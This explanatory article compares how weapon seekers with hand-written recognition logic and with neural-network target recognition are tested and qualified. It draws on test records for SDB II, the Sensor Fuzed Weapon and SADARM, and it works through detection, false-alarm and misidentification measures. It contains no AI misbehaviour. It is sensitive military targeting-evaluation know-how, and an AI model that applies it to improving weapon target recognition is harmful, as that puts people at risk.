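# Certifying neural-network target recognition in weapons, compared with qualifying rule-based seekers

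## What a seeker is and what it means to qualify one

A seeker is the part of a guided weapon that finds a target, recognises it and follows it until the weapon arrives. It has one or more sensors, usually radar, infrared or laser, and a computer that turns their readings into steering corrections. Some seekers only have to follow a laser spot that a soldier holds on a truck, because a person has already chosen the target. Others start from a rough location and have to pick out the target on their own.

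For decades engineers wrote the recognition logic of such seekers by hand, as thresholds, measured features or stored templates of a target's signature (the pattern of heat, radar return or shape that distinguishes it). They can now use a neural network instead, a program that gets its logic from training on labelled examples. Either way, an armed force wants evidence before it buys and uses the weapon. Qualification is the formal finding, from tests and analysis, that a weapon meets its requirements. Certification, a related term, is an authority's formal acceptance that a system meets a set standard. It is used mostly in aviation, though American weapons programmes also need certificates for particular matters such as safety and airworthiness.

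### One engagement, step by step

The Small Diameter Bomb II (SDB II) is a good example because American test offices have published a fair amount about it. It is a 250-pound glide bomb with fold-out wings and a seeker that combines a millimetre-wave radar, an infrared sensor and a laser sensor. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) is the Pentagon's independent reviewer of weapons tests. Its *Small Diameter Bomb Increment II (SDB II)* describes how the bomb first flies on satellite and inertial navigation to a cue, the place where the crew believes the target is. If the target moves, the launching aircraft or a third party sends a new location over a radio datalink.

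The seeker switches on near the cue. The acquisition basket is the area in which it can find a target from that point. If the target is outside the basket, the later steps cannot succeed. In a 2018 operational test, a bomb missed because corrupted datalink updates left the target outside the seeker's field of view, a failure unrelated to target recognition.

Next the seeker searches the basket and detects whatever stands out from the ground. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of recognition in radar images, describes the classic way to organise this work. Lincoln Laboratory, an American research centre, proposed it in 1993. A fast first pass discards the parts of the image that obviously hold no target. A slower pass then separates real targets from natural clutter, and the computer classifies each remaining detection by type.

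The most important distinction between target types in SDB II's published tests is whether a vehicle has wheels or tracks. Airforce Technology reported that the seeker uses this distinction to help identify and rank targets, and the programme director at Raytheon, the bomb's maker, spoke of "targeting decisions based on that classification". The seeker does not always classify its target. DOT&E's *Small Diameter Bomb Increment II* describes the seeker locating the target and then identifying it "if able".

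After classifying a target, the seeker tracks it, which means following the same object while both the object and the bomb move, and guides the bomb to impact. The crew can still call off the attack over the datalink. Unlike most other faults, a classification mistake is not corrected by the later steps, so tracking and guidance can both work perfectly and deliver the bomb to the wrong vehicle.

### Two ways to tell tracks from wheels

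Suppose an engineer has to write the classification step herself. She knows that a track tends to appear as one continuous band along the lower side of a vehicle, and wheels as a row of separate round shapes. So she writes code that scores how continuous the band is, from 0 to 1. The seeker reports a tracked vehicle if the score is above 0.7 and a wheeled one otherwise. This example is simplified, but with real rule-based seekers too, anyone who can read the rule can work out where it ought to fail. Tall grass hides the lower side of a vehicle, so the engineer can tell the testers to include it in their tests.

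Her colleague trains a network instead. He gathers several thousand images, labels each one "tracked" or "wheeled", and runs a training procedure that adjusts the network's internal numbers, its parameters, until its outputs agree with the labels. The labels are the only information about tracks and wheels that he gives it. Chern, Groener and colleagues, engineers at Lockheed Martin who built such a system for satellite images, write in *Globally-scalable Automated Target Recognition (GATR)* (2020) that filters, feature extractors and templates dominated the field for decades, whereas a network learns which features to detect. The result is a learned classifier, which he cannot read the way she reads her rule. It may have learned to detect the band along the lower side. But if most of his tracked vehicles stood on bare test ranges and most of his trucks on roads, it may have learned to detect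 the ground instead, and it would still score well on more images from the same collection.

The division between rule-based and neural-network seekers is less clear in practice. Zhou and colleagues' history of the field describes a long middle period between physical models and deep networks, when researchers designed the features by hand and often used a statistical procedure to set the boundary between classes. Some recent networks also incorporate older models of radar reflection. For a tester, the useful distinction is whether a person can read the logic and predict from it where the seeker will go wrong.

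The Pentagon's developmental testing office makes nearly the same distinction. Its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) calls programs that follow human-written rules "just software", for which standard software testing is enough. It reserves the new methods for machine learning, whose many parameters generally have no plain meaning in terms of the problem.

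### What testers check, and who signs

Engineers verify a system by checking whether it meets its specification, and validate it by checking whether it does the job its users need done. A classifier can pass verification but fail validation. For example, a seeker that labels a bulldozer "tracked" meets a specification that distinguishes tracked from wheeled vehicles, but the label doesn't help a crew looking for a tank beside a building site. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, similarly warned that technical measures of an AI component may not correlate directly with performance in operations.

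Testing comes in two phases that roughly match these questions. Developmental testing runs throughout design and checks parts, software and finally the whole weapon against technical specifications and the contract. Operational testing assesses whether ordinary service personnel can accomplish the mission with the weapon, in conditions as close to combat as the testers can arrange. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023) describes the traditional sequence for the US Air Force. A system that fails developmental testing returns to the designers, and one that passes moves on to operational testing. A system that fails operational testing returns to developmental testing, and one that passes can be fielded.

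SDB II went through all of this. The test team put the seeker in a pod on a helicopter and flew it past targets, the cheapest way to collect many looks without dropping a bomb. By 2018 these captive-carry tests had produced more than 2,260 target runs, according to *SDB II*, DOT&E's review of the programme for that fiscal year. Raytheon led a series of guided releases. The Air Force then dropped 31 bombs in a government-managed series, and 25 succeeded against jammed satellite navigation, targets that stopped and started, and more lookalikes to make classification harder.

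Operational testing began in June 2018, and seven of its first 31 releases failed. Two of those failures were still under review when DOT&E wrote. The other five were caused by a mission planning error, wrong datalink keys, an electrical fault, the corrupted updates already mentioned and a damaged seeker dome. None of the five was a misclassification. Developmental testers working with the maker's specialists might never see a crew load the wrong keys, which is a large part of the reason for operational testing.

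Each phase of testing has its own sign-off. Under the Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), a standing instruction, the programme manager budgets for the tests and confirms that the weapon is ready for the operational ones. An operational test agency, a government body separate from the programme office, plans and runs them. The maker's employees may take part only in roles they would also have once the weapon is in service. On programmes under its oversight, DOT&E must approve the test plan before testing, and it sends its own report to the Secretary of Defense and to Congress. An official called the milestone decision authority then decides whether the programme goes ahead. According to DOT&E's *SDB II* for 2015, the Air Force and Navy test agencies finished an early assessment of that weapon in February 2015, DOT&E published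 its report that May, and the decision authority approved low-rate production the same month.

These people sign for a weapon on a particular aircraft, against the conditions in the test plan, and not for the classifier by itself. DOT&E found SDB II effective "as employed by the F-15E", the aircraft on which the Air Force fielded it in fiscal year 2020. A year later the Navy tested the bomb on its F/A-18E/F, and all four missions failed. The first three failures came from configuration errors, datalink entries and aircraft software, and the cause of the fourth was still unknown.

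The independent part of this chain has become weaker. GAO, Congress's audit office, found in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) that staff cuts in 2025 had reduced DOT&E's capacity for oversight, leaving the remaining staff with more work than they could handle and without the expertise to oversee some programmes. In August 2026 DOT&E also removed all its public reports from its website, as Terrill (2026) reported in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*. This will make it harder for outsiders to see how a seeker performed in tests.

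### Can the old tests qualify a classifier that nobody wrote?

The Department of Defense's *Selected Acquisition Report (SAR)* (2013) gives the form of the SDB II requirement but not the numbers. The bomb must reach a minimum probability of destroying the target with a single shot, for each listed type of target in each listed combination of environment and threat. Testers check each case, sometimes with live releases but far more often with captive flights and simulation, and compare the results with the thresholds. Can this kind of procedure qualify a seeker whose recognition logic was learned through training?

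One answer is yes, because armed forces have always judged seekers by their results. The requirement does not specify how a seeker must recognise targets. When DOT&E assessed SDB II's classification in 2018, it reported that the seeker gave the correct label on 19 of 22 guided flights, but not how it arrived at the labels. (The score does not separate wrong labels from other faults in the remaining three.) The Department of Defense classes the use of AI as an engineering choice rather than a system requirement. On this view, if two seekers meet the same requirement, it should not matter which of them contains a neural network.

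Written logic did not make seekers predictable either. In the SDB II programme, government-managed bomb releases revealed six anomalies, including a coding error and a problem with maritime targets.

Chern and colleagues supply some evidence that the old measures also work for neural networks. They scored their network partly on recall, which is the same measure as probability of detection. After training on images of gas wells in Pennsylvania, New Mexico, Canada and Russia, the network found 90 percent of the wells in images that the team had held back. Recall was also 90 percent in North Dakota, which was not in the training data. This result is encouraging, but the test was mild because the North Dakota images contained only 44 wells, all of them stationary and photographed by the same type of satellite, and nobody was trying to hide them.

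The opposing answer starts from the fact that testers can try only a small part of the conditions a weapon will meet. Five target types, ten viewing angles, five ranges, five kinds of weather and five backgrounds make 6,250 combinations, nearly three times the number of SDB II's captive runs. Testers have accepted such gaps because they had grounds for inferring how a system would perform in untested conditions. The performance of physical systems mostly changes smoothly between two tested points, and engineers tend to know in advance where it will not. Aircraft testers, for example, expect trouble near the speed of sound.

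The Pentagon's guidebook warns that for most uses of machine learning, "no physical or empirical theory exists" that would predict where the equivalent trouble spots lie. Small changes in input can produce large changes in output, and performance can be poor at scattered points inside the tested range as well as at its edges. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) also lists among its main challenges that black-box components lead to unknown performance in untested scenarios.

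The National Academies' committee went further and concluded that the existing test processes, which had served the Air Force well for 70 years, fail when applied to AI. One reason it gave is that the rigid handover from developmental to operational testing works very badly for software that developers keep retraining. That criticism doesn't apply to a seeker whose network stays frozen from the first test to the last. But the committee also argued that a model in the field is certain to meet conditions missing from its training data, which is true of a frozen network too.

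Both camps want the table of results, but they disagree about how far a pass in one cell justifies expecting a pass in the untested cells next to it. Suppose each of the two tracked-vehicle classifiers passes in clear air at two kilometres and at four. There is a reason to expect the hand-written rule to pass at three, because the band along the vehicle's side gets gradually smaller and fainter with distance, and the score should fall with it. There is no such reason for the network, so the testers need a substitute. They might fly many more runs, examine the training data or the model itself, keep a person in the decision, or allow the weapon only in conditions close to those they tested.

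## How a rule-based seeker is specified and tested

The Sensor Fuzed Weapon, or CBU-97, is an American cluster bomb for stopping columns of armoured vehicles. Engineers at Textron Defense Systems began developing it in 1985, with its recognition logic built into electronic circuits. Auditors and test officials published reports on it for more than a decade, and these show roughly how much a written rule helps testers and what testers missed despite having one.

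### Forty projectiles, one decision each

The bomb carries ten canisters, each holding four projectiles about the size of a hockey puck. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Devastating Impact of Sensor Fuzed Weapons* (1998) describes a typical low-level attack. The aircraft drops the bomb at about 300 feet. About a second later, the casing opens and throws out the canisters, which hang from parachutes for about eight seconds. A rocket motor then spins each canister, and the projectiles fly off about 100 feet above the ground. The 40 projectiles cover an area of about 500 by 1,200 feet.

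Each projectile scans the ground with an infrared sensor, which measures heat, but cannot steer or follow anything. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Acquisition of the Sensor Fuzed Weapon* (1995) states that projectiles "do not seek targets but recognize infrared signatures of operating vehicles". When the circuits recognise such a signature, the projectile fires a metal slug at the heat source, typically the engine compartment. The seeker therefore decides only whether to fire.

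The original sensor detected only heat. DOT&E's *Sensor Fuzed Weapon (SFW)*, a review for fiscal year 1998, describes an upgrade meant to cope better with cooler targets and with countermeasures, such as smoke and flares, that hide targets or mislead the sensor. The improved projectile detects heat in two infrared bands and has a laser range finder that measures an object's height, so the projectile no longer relies on heat alone. If it finds no target, its warhead detonates at a preset time.

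### How physics gives the test list

The real detection logic is not public, but a made-up rule shows how engineers get from logic to tests. Suppose the projectile fires if it finds a patch at least 20 degrees warmer than the surrounding ground, at least a metre wide and, in the improved version, at least a metre high. An engine cover at 60 degrees is 55 degrees warmer than a winter field at 5 degrees, so the projectile fires. Over desert sand at 45 degrees the difference is only 15 degrees, so it does not. Under this rule, the projectile will not fire at this engine cover when the ground is warmer than 40 degrees. The engineers can calculate that limit before any flight test and ask for tests on either side of it.

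The other conditions work in the same way. Each one changes a quantity that the engineers put into the rule themselves.

| Condition | What it changes in the made-up rule | What testers add to the list |
|---|---|---|
| Engine heat | The temperature difference, from the vehicle's side | Vehicles idling and vehicles on the move |
| Background temperature | The temperature difference, from the ground's side | Day and night, desert and snow |
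| Vehicle speed | How long the patch stays in view, and so how well the sensor measures its width | Parked columns and moving ones |
| Height of the projectile | How large the patch appears | The highest and lowest points at which the projectile scans |
| Decoys and smoke | Extra warm patches, or a weaker difference | Approved countermeasures, one at a time and together |

The table also shows that the Air Force deliberately limited the requirement to certain targets. According to GAO's *Munitions Procurement* (1991), the weapon had to work against idling or moving vehicles, by day or night and in all weathers. This excludes a tank that has stood all night with its engine off, because the sensor measures heat.

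The aircraft's height and speed also matter because the bomb is unguided, and the longer it falls, the further the wind can push it away from the vehicles. The Air Force measured the weapon's performance over seven release heights from 200 to 8,500 feet, six dive angles and three speeds. That makes 126 combinations, without counting different vehicle types, seasons or countermeasures. In the first phase of operational testing, the Air Force used 35 bombs, which cost $35 million.

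The programme office fed its test results into a model that estimated kill probabilities at untested heights and speeds. In simulations, the weapon became less effective as height increased and speed fell, as the physics would suggest. But models can be wrong. In 1995 the Inspector General found that another Air Force model, used to work out how many bombs to buy, contained incorrect kill probabilities for this weapon. The Air Force noticed the errors only when the auditors asked about the figures.

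### Checking the rule without dropping a bomb

Engineers can check much of a written rule at a desk. They start by numbering the requirements, one of which might be that the projectile shall fire only if the patch is at least 20 degrees warmer than its surroundings. Next to each requirement they record the lines of code, or in this weapon the part of the circuit, that carry it out, and the test that checks them. Reviewers then look for requirements with no code, which mean that a function is missing, and for code with no requirement, which the engineers have to justify or remove.

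Testers also test every branch of the code. A branch is a point where the program can take one of two paths, here firing or holding fire. Two tests, one with a hot, wide, tall object and one with a cold object of the same size, cover both paths, but both would still pass if the programmer had forgotten the height check. Careful testers therefore show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. For three conditions this takes four tests, one with an object that meets all of them and three with objects that each fail only one. These tests reveal the missing height check because the projectile fires at a hot, wide patch that lies flat on the ground. Aviation's software standard requires this stricter testing for its most critical code. Testers also try values just above and below each threshold, such as 19.9 and 20.1 degrees, to catch a mistyped number.

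A clean result verifies that the code implements the rule, but it does not validate the 20-degree threshold, because the right value depends on real tanks and terrain. In 1990 the Inspector General doubted that the planned tests would settle this for the Sensor Fuzed Weapon, and asked for them to use representative Soviet vehicle types, heat signatures and terrain.

Requirements and tests should also be traceable to the documents that officials use when they decide whether to buy. For this weapon they were not. The programme's approved baseline, which the Air Force reported to Congress, gave release heights from 200 to 20,000 feet, but the Air Force's matrix for measuring kills stopped at 8,500 feet. Textron's contract specified only level flight at 200 feet and 500 knots, and the company ran its development flights under those conditions. The auditors concluded that Congress was getting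 a misleading picture. The Air Force replied that the requirement was an average over a representative set of conditions, and that high-altitude attack had never been part of the original requirement.

The Air Force had a point about the matrix, but the auditors' complaint is still valid because the baseline still listed 20,000 feet. GAO also reported in 1991 that the programme office expected the weapon to meet its requirement when averaged over all heights and speeds. This is a problem because a weapon can meet an average while performing badly at the top of those ranges.

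### The public test record

According to GAO, by May 1991 the Air Force had completed 35 developmental tests, of which 33 succeeded, and 14 operational tests, of which 11 succeeded. The test manager blamed the three operational failures on the aircraft's bomb release equipment. Across 27 tests with live warheads, the weapon killed an average of about 60 percent more vehicles per pass than required, though it fell short of the requirement in five of them.

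There was less evidence on countermeasures. The Air Force had run ten tests with several countermeasures at once, but the programme office had analysed only three of them. The weapon exceeded its requirement in all three. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Review of the Sensor Fuzed Weapon* (1992) noted that the baseline set no required number of kills under countermeasures. The auditors also objected that the Air Force had not set specific results for the weapon to achieve before each later production decision. By 1995 the baseline had a line for kills under countermeasures, but the public version omits the figure.

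The tests stayed close to the conditions that suited the weapon. Of the 45 bombs that the Air Force used or planned to use in its two phases of initial operational testing, 42 were for release at 3,000 feet or below. The Air Force removed all releases above 5,000 feet from the second phase, and DOT&E agreed because the Air Force was willing to wait for a tail kit that would correct for wind. In May 1996 DOT&E found the weapon effective only from low altitude, in level flight or a shallow dive. Because engineers understood the seeker, they knew in advance that the weapon would struggle at height and could explain why, so the Air Force could restrict its use and order a remedy.

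DOT&E reported in 1998 that performance problems with the improved version's new laser sensor during technical testing had delayed the programme. In a later review covering fiscal year 2004, also titled *Sensor Fuzed Weapon (SFW)*, DOT&E reported that the improved weapon met all its requirements in 2002. When the Air Force then lengthened the delay before the canisters' parachutes open, it dropped a single bomb against the same array of targets as before, and the result again exceeded the requirement.

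Nearly all of these figures are kills per pass or successful tests. The exact kill probability is classified, and the published reports give no count of projectiles that fired at something other than a vehicle. The public record therefore would not show whether a bomb that stopped more tanks than required also sent slugs into burning wrecks or civilian lorries.

### A shell that passed at 15 kilometres and failed at 19

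The Army's Sense and Destroy Armor (SADARM) was an artillery shell with two submunitions, small independent warheads that searched for armoured vehicles as they fell and spun. GAO's *Sense and Destroy Armor* (1993) describes a seeker that combined an infrared telescope with a millimetre-wave sensor, which both sent out radar and received natural radiation. A processor determined whether to fire based on detections from both.

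Reliability was poor from the start. In 1992 the Army fired 46 submunitions and could score 43, of which only seven worked properly. Engineers identified 39 root causes of the failures, including torn parachutes, misaligned detonators and broken antenna cables. After further firings the Army declared all 39 resolved. In June 1993 it began a final series in which 72 submunitions had to hit 24 targets, but it stopped after firing 42. Nine had hit, eight had landed within ten feet, six had missed widely, 12 had destroyed themselves on the ground and seven were duds.

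The 12 submunitions that destroyed themselves are the most relevant to a study of seekers. The Army had laid out the range so that each submunition would pass over two or three targets, so all of them should have fired. Army investigators thought failures of the millimetre-wave sensor probably explained seven of the 12. They could not always tell whether the hardware or the software was at fault, and they never found the root cause of many failures in the series because the tests had not recorded enough data. They also learned that submunitions had been colliding in flight during earlier tests, and that other faults had hidden how serious this was.

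The fixes seemed to work. DOT&E's *Sense and Destroy Armor (SADARM)* reports that nine shells scored eight hits at 18 kilometres in 1996. In 1997 the Army fired at 15 kilometres in rain, sun and snow, at vehicles behind foliage, nets and earth banks. DOT&E concluded that a working submunition could find and destroy a target below it in varied conditions.

In August 1998 soldiers fired 120 shells at 19.4 kilometres at an array almost identical to one from the year before. They did not get the required number of kills, and DOT&E judged the system not effective. It listed three possible causes. The first was reliability, which the Army had measured at 73 percent at 15 kilometres and 44 percent at 18, against a requirement of 80 percent. The second was the wind. In the 1997 tests the crews had aimed using wind measurements from the target area, which troops in combat would not have, whereas in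 1998 the soldiers used measurements taken near their own guns. The third was countermeasures. The recognition logic was therefore never fully ruled out as a cause, although most of the known causes lay in getting a working submunition to the right place.

### What the lists left out

An extra four kilometres and a different wind reading were enough to worsen SADARM's results between 1997 and 1998, with no change to its logic. Such drops were common. DOT&E found that reliability in operational tests across its programmes was typically two to four times worse than in developmental tests, and sometimes more than ten times worse.

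Wars also change the conditions in which weapons are used. The Air Force had planned for low-level attacks with the Sensor Fuzed Weapon. In the 1991 Gulf War, bad weather and ground fire made about a third of attack sorties ineffective, and many aircraft had to release their weapons above the best altitude. Pilots came to prefer heights that the Air Force had barely tested.

The recognition logic itself could also behave unexpectedly. Another Textron weapon, the Wide Area Munition, waits on the ground and launches an infrared submunition over a passing vehicle. In September 1997 the Army fired six at moving T-72 tanks. DOT&E's *Wide Area Munition (WAM)* reports that three hit, all in places that did not seem to match what engineers expected from earlier tests. Of the other three, one had fired at a target far out of range and another in the wrong direction, both in gusty wind. DOT&E planned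 to compare the hits with a database of captive flights from 1995. If the sensor readings matched the old ones, the engineers could work through the aiming rule with those readings to find the step where their prediction had gone wrong.

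## Detection, false-alarm and misidentification requirements

The main public measure for the Sensor Fuzed Weapon, kills per pass, doesn't count shots at things other than targets. A recognition requirement has to cover both kills and those shots, whether engineers wrote the seeker's logic or a network learned it. The measures are simple fractions, and most misunderstandings come from the choice of denominator.

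### What to divide by

The probability of detection is the share of real targets presented to the seeker that it detects. If testers present 100 tanks and the seeker detects 90, the probability is 0.9. Testers have to decide which targets to count. A commander would count the SDB II miss caused by corrupted datalink updates as a failure, but an engineer judging the recognition logic would leave it out, because the target was never in the seeker's view.

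A false alarm is a report of a target where there is none. The false-alarm probability per look is the number of false alarms divided by the number of looks at places without a target. In radar, a look is often a reading of one cell, the smallest patch of ground that the radar can separate from its neighbours. If cells are 30 centimetres wide, a square kilometre contains about 11 million of them, so a probability of 0.001 per cell would produce about 11,000 false alarms there. Later processing merges neighbouring alarms and discards most of the others. Mission planners care about the false alarms that remain, which testers report per square kilometre. At 0.1 per square kilometre, a seeker that searches two square kilometres raises about one false alarm in every five attacks. For a weapon that waits in one place, a rate per hour is more useful.

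None of the common measures that Zhou and colleagues list in radar recognition research is expressed per unit of area. A programme office therefore needs to know the cell size and what the later processing removes before it can use a published false-alarm rate in a requirement.

The misidentification rate is the share of non-targets, such as lorries, that the seeker declares to be targets. Suppose it is 2 percent per look, and the seeker looks at each lorry 20 times as it approaches. If the errors are independent, the seeker will misidentify about a third of the lorries at least once. If it misidentifies the same lorries on every look, the share stays at 2 percent. A 2 percent requirement is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies per look or per lorry.

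The probability of correct classification is the share of classified objects that get the right label. SDB II gave the correct label in 19 of 22 guided flights, or 86 percent. A confusion matrix breaks this figure down, with a row for each true class and a column for each declared class. The matrix below is a made-up example for 300 vehicles.

| True class | Declared tank | Declared armoured carrier | Declared lorry |
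|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tanks | 90 | 8 | 2 |
| 100 armoured carriers | 10 | 85 | 5 |
| 100 lorries | 2 | 4 | 94 |

The seeker labels 269 of the 300 correctly, or 90 percent. If only tanks are valid targets, it misidentifies 2 percent of lorries and 10 percent of carriers as tanks, or 6 percent of all non-targets. It would therefore meet a contract limit of 5 percent in a test with lorries alone but fail in a test with both. If carriers are valid targets too, confusing them with tanks no longer counts as misidentifying a non-target, but the share of lorries declared targets rises to 6 percent. The matrix also covers only the classes its makers thought of. Unless the seeker can output "unknown", it will label an ambulance, which has no row in the matrix, as one of the three existing classes.

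### One tank among fifty lorries

In this test, the seeker declared 102 vehicles to be tanks and was right about 90 of them, or 88 percent. That percentage depends on the testers having presented as many tanks as lorries. If the seeker searches an area with one tank and 50 lorries, its probability of detection is still 0.9 and its misidentification rate for lorries is still 0.02. On average it will declare 0.9 tanks correctly (1 × 0.9) and 1.0 lorries wrongly (50 × 0.02), so about 47 percent of its declarations (0.9 out of 1.9) will be right.

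Better detection would hardly increase the share of declarations that are correct. Even if the seeker never missed a tank, the share would rise only to 50 percent. At the original detection rate, it would fall to 8 percent with 500 lorries in the area. For 90 percent of declarations to be correct among 50 lorries, the misidentification rate would have to fall from 0.02 to 0.002, and testers need far more runs to demonstrate a limit that low.

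The share of correct declarations also differs from the share of weapons that hit the right vehicle. If the weapon looks at the 51 vehicles in random order, makes independent errors and attacks the first one it declares to be a tank, it will hit the tank about 57 percent of the time and a lorry about 40 percent. A requirement should therefore specify the outcome the armed force can accept and the traffic it expects, and derive the misidentification limit from those.

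### Moving the threshold

Detectors and classifiers usually end by comparing a score with a threshold. A lower threshold catches more targets but lets through more false alarms. In a simplified radar model, echo strength varies randomly, with an average of 1 for an empty cell and 30 for a vehicle assumed to fill one cell. If both echoes follow an exponential distribution, a common model for radar, the chance that an echo exceeds a threshold T is e^(−T/average).

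| Threshold | False-alarm probability per cell | False alarms per square kilometre, with 30 cm cells | Probability of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6 | 1 in 100 | 111,000 | 86% |
| 6.9 | 1 in 1,000 | 11,100 | 79% |
| 13.8 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 11 | 63% |

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots detection probability (the last column) against false-alarm probability (the second column) for every possible threshold. A detector whose curve lies above another's detects more targets at the same false-alarm probability. A detector can reach 86 percent detection or one false alarm in a million looks, but not both, so a requirement has to set the two figures for the same threshold and conditions.

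### Keeping the false-alarm rate constant

If engineers fix the threshold at 6.9 and the seeker flies from a field to rougher ground, where the average empty cell returns an echo twice as strong, the false-alarm probability rises from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 32. Constant-false-alarm-rate (CFAR) detection prevents this by measuring the background around each cell and adjusting the threshold to it.

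The simplest version averages the neighbouring cells and sets the threshold by multiplying that average by a fixed number, which engineers choose to give the false-alarm probability they want. *StreamAZ* (2026), a paper on processing radar images line by line, uses this method to find ships. For N neighbours and a false-alarm probability P, the exponential model gives a multiplier of N × (P^(−1/N) − 1). With 20 neighbours and a probability of 1 in 1,000, the multiplier is 8.25. It would be 6.9 if the true average were known, but an average of only 20 cells is an uncertain estimate. Detectors usually skip the cells right next to the one under test, in case the target spills over into them.

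On the rougher ground, the threshold now doubles along with the background. The false-alarm rate stays the same, but the seeker detects fewer vehicles because they stand out less. The method also assumes that the neighbours resemble the cell under test. If ten of the 20 neighbours are in a quiet field with an average of 1 and the other ten are in a wood with an average of 4, an empty cell just inside the wood causes a false alarm about once in 84 looks instead of once in 1,000. Engineers have designed several variants for such edges, but *RF-LEGO* (2026), which describes a partly learned replacement, notes that these variants still need expert tuning and are still sensitive to uneven backgrounds.

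CFAR controls only the false alarms that come from the background. A lorry stands out from a field as clearly as a tank does, so CFAR does nothing to reduce misidentification.

### Giving a network the same property

An ordinary neural network does not have a constant false-alarm rate. Diskin, Beer and colleagues trained one to detect a signal in simulated noise of varying strength (*CFARnet*, 2022). It separated signal from noise well at any one noise level, but the same threshold gave very different false-alarm rates at different levels. Training rewarded correct answers over the whole mixture of noise levels and did not penalise errors for being concentrated at one level.

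A penalty during training can help keep a network's false-alarm rate constant across noise settings. For each of many settings, the computer generates a batch of samples without a target and records the network's scores. The penalty grows as the distributions of scores in different settings diverge. If the distribution is the same in every setting, any fixed threshold gives the same false-alarm rate in all of them.

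In the first experiment, the resulting network had a nearly constant false-alarm rate and was almost as accurate as the ordinary network. It processed 10,000 samples in 0.8 milliseconds, while the most accurate classical method took 25. In two other experiments it was slightly less accurate at individual settings. But when Diskin and colleagues allowed at most 1 percent false alarms at every setting, it usually detected the most, because the ordinary network's threshold had to be strict enough for its worst setting. The method requires simulated data in which engineers control every setting, and very low false-alarm rates remained difficult. A weapon needs those low rates, and real terrain will differ from the simulation.

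Some later designs keep most of the classical procedure. Chen, Sato and Peng (2026), in *Hermitian Positive Definite Neural Networks for Matrix-CFAR Geometric Signal Detection*, used a network only to estimate the background. They trained it on simulated data and tested it on real radar recordings of the sea. It matched or beat the conventional calculation in five of six versions and was slightly worse in the sixth. The network in *A Novel Radar Constant False Alarm Rate Detection Algorithm* (2025) keeps the noise in a known statistical distribution, so engineers can still calculate the threshold from a formula.

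Other designs take the whole score from the network and set the threshold from data. Bai, Tang and Xu (2026), in *Complex VAE with Heavy-Tailed Likelihood for Radar Target Detection in Sea Clutter*, trained a network to reproduce radar echoes from empty sea, so that a badly reproduced echo suggests a target. They set the threshold at the score that 1 percent of a separate set of empty samples exceeded. On a second recording, the false-alarm rate stayed close to 1 percent. This is a mild test because, judging by the times in their file names, the two recordings were made 22 seconds apart.

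Rouzoumka, Pinsolle and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Radar Detection with Complex VAEs*, tested a similar network on two recordings from the South African coast. On one, the network was "clearly miscalibrated" and needed stronger targets than a classical detector to reach the same probability of detection. It improved when they first normalised each echo by its neighbours, which is the idea behind CFAR, and combining the network with a classical detector then gave the best results on both recordings.

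### Standard and extended operating conditions

Every performance figure for a seeker applies to particular operating conditions, meaning the target, sensor and environment settings of the test. Radar recognition researchers distinguish standard from extended conditions, mostly using a dataset called MSTAR. The US Air Force Research Laboratory and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, released it in the late 1990s (Shaya 2026, *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*). Its public version has images of ten vehicles, including a T-72 tank, a lorry and a bulldozer. According to the survey *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (2020), the images include a view from every degree around the vehicle.

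Under the standard condition, researchers train a classifier on images taken with the radar looking down at 17 degrees and test it on images taken at 15 degrees. Extended conditions make the test images differ more from the training images. In those described in *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition* (2025), the test images are taken at 30 or 45 degrees, show a different version of the same vehicle, or contain added noise. Researchers have not agreed on a single set of extended tests, which makes published results hard to compare, according to the 2020 survey.

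Shaya's network scored 99.1 percent under the standard condition. It still scored 73.3 percent after Shaya blanked out the vehicle in every training and test image. Guessing would give 10 percent. An MSTAR score therefore doesn't measure only vehicle recognition.

*ATRNet-STAR* (2025) introduces a newer dataset of 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scene and tests ten networks on it. Guessing at random among the 40 types would score 2.5 percent.

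| Difference between training and test images | Best accuracy of the ten networks |
|---|---|
| None (random division of the images) | 96.4% |
| Radar frequency band | 89.2% |
| Polarisation (orientation of the radar waves) | 84.6% |
| Downward angle: 15 degrees in training, 30 to 60 in the test | 43.1% |
| Scene: open ground in training, city, factory and woodland in the test | 33.6% |
| Side of the vehicle: a 60-degree sector in training, the rest in the test | 29.0% |

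No single network achieved all of these scores. The network in the first row scored 96.4 percent, but fell to 19.5 percent when the scene changed. Shaya's network fell from 96.8 percent on held-back images of its training scenes to 22.8 percent on new scenes.

These falls in accuracy overstate the danger in some ways. The classifiers had to tell 40 vehicle types apart, so confusing two makes of car counted as an error, though it would not matter to a weapon that only has to avoid cars. Weapon developers would also train on more than one downward angle. But the 96.4 percent is probably too high. Shaya warns that a random division can put nearly identical images of the same vehicle in both the training and test sets.

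Averages hide some of the worst results. The 43.1 percent for downward angle is an average of 63 percent at 30 degrees, 45 percent at 45 degrees and 21 percent at 60 degrees. Shaya measured the same effect with a fixed number of training images. Accuracy averaged 57 percent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39 percent when it was 30 degrees away and 26 percent when it was 45 degrees away. A requirement should therefore set a minimum for each condition, or at least for the worst one. An average over release heights was a poor requirement for the Sensor Fuzed Weapon for the same reason.

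In another of Shaya's experiments, a network trained on images of 30 vehicle types at both 15 and 60 degrees, and of ten others at 15 degrees only. When tested at 60 degrees, it labelled 89.5 percent of the images of those ten types as one of the other 30. Its accuracy on the 30 types was 69 percent, so a tester who checked only those would have had little warning of the problem. As a simple safeguard, Shaya suggests that the system refer an image to a human analyst when the nearest training angle for a candidate type is too far from the radar's angle, which is always known.

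### What the threshold means

The threshold in the made-up rule for the Sensor Fuzed Weapon was a temperature difference, which engineers can measure on a real vehicle without the seeker. The CFAR multiplier is also physical, since it compares the strength of one echo with the average of its neighbours. It depends on an assumption about how the background varies, which the sea often violates, but engineers can check that assumption by measuring the sea.

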